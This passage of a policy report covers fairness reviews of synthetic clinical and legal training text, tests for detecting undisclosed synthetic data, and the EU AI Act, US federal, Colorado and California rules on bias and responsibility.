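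A limit also needs a rule for uncertain results. *Same Model, Different People* audited the same models under different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision. Changing the settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained the limit of 0.05, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* likewise found that a fixed cutoff gave inconsistent results when the researchers divided the same data differently. A sensible rule is to pass a dataset if the whole interval is within the limit, fail it if the whole interval is outside, and otherwise call the result undecided.

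A failed review and a failed test should have different consequences. If the synthetic notes fail the review, the developer should keep them out of training until they are repaired. This is a mild penalty because new notes are easy to generate. The comparison on real patients should decide whether the classifier goes into use. If the synthetic data make results worse for any group by more than the limit, the developer should release the version trained without them, provided that version meets the limits. If the result for a group is inconclusive, a named person should accept the risk in writing, with a date for checking again once more cases are available.

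The record of a bias review should include the exact version of the dataset, the limits and who set them, every result including the failures, any groups the reviewers could not assess, and any repairs. *FairSelect* (2026) planted known biases in synthetic clinical datasets to test fairness methods, and saved the settings for each dataset in a manifest file. A hospital could test its own reviewers in the same way by giving them a copy of the data with a planted 5-point gap in label rates. If they missed the gap, their approval of the original data would be little evidence that it had no gap of that size.

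### Detecting undisclosed synthetic data

A hospital that buys a classifier may not know whether the vendor trained it on synthetic data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, developed a test based on the idea that a classifier trained on synthetic text will be unusually confident about other synthetic text. The auditor collects real examples of the task, has an LLM write synthetic ones, and trains ten classifiers on only real text and ten on data that includes synthetic text. All twenty then classify 200 synthetic texts. The auditor finds the average confidence that best separates the two sets of classifiers, and checks whether the vendor's classifier falls above or below it.

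| What the auditor can do | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Query the classifier with synthetic texts | 13% |
| Query it with real texts, when its training data were a mixture | about 33% |
| Inspect the model's internals and design special queries | 6% |

Guessing would be wrong half the time. The middle row matters most to a hospital that prefers to use its own notes as queries, because augmented training data is usually a mixture.

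These error rates come from tests in which half of the classifiers had used synthetic data. If only 100 of 1,000 vendors secretly used it, and the first method were wrong 13% of the time for both kinds of vendor, it would correctly flag 87 of the 100 and wrongly flag 117 of the other 900, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested only film reviews, news topics and spam, with text from older LLMs such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Results for medical or legal text from newer generators could be better or worse.

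An auditor with the training texts can look for synthetic ones directly, but legal and clinical writing is repetitive and easily looks artificial. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) score text on the variety of its vocabulary, its use of rare phrases and how much its predictability varies between several language models. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text by mistake, a version of the score flagged 21% of the clean legal and clinical documents. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of 100 clean documents reduced this to 4.4%. The clean documents were themselves made from templates, so these results are weak evidence about real files. In another small experiment, removing the highest-scoring text eventually deleted genuine documents. A hospital that cleaned its data this way could lose real notes about the patients whom its staff describe in the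 most standard phrases.

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) test whether a language model was trained on suspected documents by comparing how well it predicts them with how well it predicts documents it has never seen. When they allowed the method to wrongly flag 1% of documents that were not in the training data, it identified 15.2% of the synthetic documents used to fine-tune one model and 53.5% of the medical questions and answers used to fine-tune another.

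Testing a whole collection is easier, because weak signals add up across documents. When the model had been trained on half of the synthetic documents in a collection, the test flagged the collection at least 96.7% of the time. When the model had been trained on only a tenth of them, the test did so 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the size of the collection. A vendor who used a small part of a suspected dataset would therefore usually go undetected.

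The method also needs the probability the model gives to each word, the original model from before fine-tuning, and some documents known to be in or out of the training data. A vendor's classifier that returns only a label provides none of these. A hospital with full access to a fine-tuned LLM could use the method to check whether its test notes were in the training data. In most other cases, a hospital will learn more from a contract that requires the vendor to disclose and document synthetic data than from any of these tests.

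## What the law requires before deployment

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require developers to examine the training data of some legal and medical classifiers for bias, including synthetic data. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but a late amendment postponed it. American rules deal less with training data and more with how a hospital or court uses a tool.

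### When the European duties start

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting dates of those requirements.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including some court tools and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
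| Products under EU safety law, including many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, then, no court or hospital classifier has to meet these requirements yet, although data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply.

The delay arose because the official European standards for complying with the Act are late. A developer that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

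Systems put on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using a classifier put on the market in 2027 indefinitely. However, retraining the same network on a new batch of synthetic notes may count as a significant design change, which would end the exemption.

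### Which court and hospital tools are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give examples.

| What the tool does | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Suggests to a judge how the law applies to the facts, or drafts the judgment | Yes |
| Extracts facts from repetitive claims, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision | Yes |
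| Only extracts the facts and groups the claims | Can be exempt |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Sorts claims and recommends whether they are admissible | Yes |
| Anonymises judgments, or assigns cases by judges' workload | No |
| Ranks emergency patients by priority | Yes |
| Schedules medical appointments | No |

By this reading, the Stuttgart court's OLGA could be exempt as long as it only extracts details and sorts appeals. It would probably lose the exemption if it also proposed wording for the judgment. A tool like Brazil's Victor would be a harder case in Europe, because advice on which appeals pass a court's filter resembles advice on admissibility.

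A tool stays in the high-risk class even if a judge makes the final decision. A developer can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles individuals. The developer itself assesses whether the exemption applies, and must document that assessment and register the system. Software that a party's lawyer uses falls outside the category for courts.

Medical software usually qualifies as high-risk under a different rule. The software must be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the European Commission says the product must also require an outside conformity assessment. Emergency triage software that meets both conditions must comply by August 2028, and triage software that is not a medical device must comply by December 2027.

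Whether Article 10 applies to the readmission classifier described earlier depends on these definitions. It will apply if the classifier is a medical device that needs outside assessment. If not, the classifier might fall outside the high-risk rules, because choosing which discharged patients get a telephone call does not look like emergency triage. The rules would still cover it if it decides who is eligible for a public service, which is another listed use.

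The rules for medical devices may change again. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would keep AI devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Council of the European Union reports that the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough to limit particular duties under the Act. The duties it may limit include those in Article 10.

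### What Article 10 requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 10* applies to training, validation and test data. It requires developers to:

- examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find
- identify gaps in the data and how to address them
- manage the data's origin, labelling and preparation, and the assumptions about what the data measure.

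The bias examination must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence later inputs. This happens, for example, when a hospital trains a new classifier on diagnoses that the old one prompted.

The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the groups on whom the system will be used. Article 10 contains no numerical limits and no separate test for synthetic text, so a developer has to decide what counts as sufficient.

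A combination of datasets can meet the quality criteria even if none of them does alone, a provision that matters especially for data augmentation. This is sensible, since a developer may add synthetic notes about women because the real notes describe mostly men. But it could also tempt developers to rely on dilution. A developer who counted only notes would have called the previous section's mixed dataset representative, although its labels were still skewed between groups.

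### Using sensitive data to find bias

A reviewer needs to know people's ethnicity to check label rates or errors by ethnic group, and European law treats that information as sensitive. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment replaced that paragraph with a wider version in Article 4a.

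The conditions remain strict:

- The processing must be strictly necessary.
- Other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", cannot do the job effectively.
- The organisation must secure the data, limit their reuse and control who sees them.
- No other party may receive or access them.
- The organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
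- Its records must explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The main change is that more groups may use the permission. Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers the hospitals and courts that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. It does not require these newly covered groups to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so developers can start checking their data before the duties begin.

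Sensitive data include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A developer therefore does not need to rely on Article 4a to label patients as men or women, although the medical notes themselves are health data.

#### Why synthetic data cannot vouch for themselves

The second condition seems to mean that a reviewer should try synthetic data first. That works for some checks, such as whether the synthetic notes about one group contain more words expressing doubt, but not for checking whether the synthetic data match reality.

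In the previous section's example, the generator's unequal "high risk" rates were wrong only because real patients in both groups returned equally often, which the hospital had verified. If the real rates had differed in the same way, the notes would have been accurate. A reviewer can't tell which is true without knowing each real patient's group.

A developer can use this argument to meet the condition, but has to make it for the particular check. It would be reasonable to run every check that needs no sensitive data, write down which questions remain, and use real labels only for those. A "strictly necessary" sample should still be large enough to detect a gap, because a smaller one would expose people's data without answering the question.

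The ban on sharing is also a problem because the hospital often has the group labels while the developer has the synthetic notes. Under the wider permission, the hospital can run the classifier itself and send the developer only the error rates by group, as long as the groups are large enough that the figures don't identify anyone.

The deletion rule makes later checks harder. If a hospital deletes the labels after correcting a bias and its patient population changes the following year, it may have to collect the labels again. Article 4a permits hospitals to use such labels, but a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity still has to ask its patients.

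### The American rules

Under the US health department's 2024 anti-discrimination regulations, hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal funding must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support patient care decisions (45 CFR 92.210). Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

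The duty to search for tools that use race as an input is narrower than the ban, which also covers tools that do not. Such a search would have missed the cost algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients, because that algorithm did not use race. Free text is awkward for a different reason, which is that a note may state or imply the patient's race without any field called "race".

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as health care, jobs, housing and legal services. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to describe their training data and how they had checked it for bias. Users had to assess the system's impact every year, tell people it was being used and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human.

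In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers then worked on a narrower replacement centred on notice and human review. The 2024 duties are therefore a poor guide to current obligations, and a hospital should check the latest text of the state and federal rules.

California's court rule 10.430, in effect since September 2025, requires any state court that allows its staff to use generative AI to adopt a written policy. The policy must forbid using the AI to discriminate unlawfully, and must require people to check its output for errors and remove biased content. The rule covers court staff, and judges only when they are not deciding cases. A classifier that returns only a label probably falls outside the rule, even if an LLM wrote its training data.

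### What each set of rules demands

| | Review of training data | Testing of outcomes | Documentation | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Accuracy, including for specific groups | Detailed technical file | Required |
| US federal health rule | Not specified | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce risk; no set test | Not specified | Not specified |
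| Colorado's 2024 law | Developer describes its checks | Yearly assessment by the user | From developer and user | Appeal to a human where feasible |
| California court rule | None | None | Written court policy | Users check and correct the output |

The European rules come closest to requiring a bias review. None of the four requires a developer to compare versions of the classifier trained with and without the synthetic data, and none sets a maximum gap between groups. A developer could therefore comply with all four and still not know whether its synthetic notes had made the classifier less fair.

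### Who is responsible

Suppose one firm generates discharge notes, a second trains a high-risk classifier on them and sells it under its own name, and a hospital uses the classifier. Under the AI Act, the second firm is the provider, so it must comply with Article 10. It can't excuse a skewed dataset because another firm generated the notes.

The second firm needs the generator's version, the prompts and any seed records to examine the notes properly. Article 25 requires a written agreement between a provider and any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and since the 2026 amendment a breach of this duty can lead to a fine. Writing notes to order looks like a service. It is less clear whether a ready-made dataset is covered, because the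 list doesn't mention data. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The second firm should therefore settle access to the prompts and seed records before it buys the notes.

The hospital, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Courts and other public bodies that deploy Annex III systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or modifies it substantially. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and allow testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A court that commissions a classifier and puts it into service under its own name is the provider from the start.

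The American health rule makes the hospital mainly responsible. A vendor that receives no federal health funding may have no duty under the rule, so the hospital depends on its contract with the vendor. Colorado's 2024 law gave separate duties to the developer and the user but none to a firm that supplied only training data.

### Objections from industry and campaigners

Device makers object to being checked twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. Its manufacturer must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety after release, so the trade group argues that a separate AI procedure would add cost but no meaningful check for patients. It wants AI requirements applied through device law alone. The 2026 amendment kept both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe now looks to the revision of device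 law to get this change.

In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the campaign group Health Action International opposes the same change. It argues that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning, and that copying AI Act requirements into device law would not make up for the loss.

The industry is right that one assessment could serve both purposes, but proof of clinical validity does not necessarily include a comparison between groups. Patients would lose a real protection if the rules moved into device law without the duty to examine training data for bias. If device law took over that duty along with the others, the move would do little harm.

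Legal scholars disagree about the delay too. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed those demands without fixing them. Officials reply that companies could not reasonably comply without standards or national authorities in place. Neither argument is any help to the people whom unexamined classifiers may misjudge during the delay, which is 16 months for court tools.

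Privacy is the main worry about Article 4a. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that sensitive data still be used for bias checks only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test and applies the safeguards to everyone who uses the permission. The European Union justifies the wider scope on the grounds that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, which the developer may never see. That is a good reason to let hospitals check for themselves, but each hospital that does so will hold another set of sensitive records to protect.
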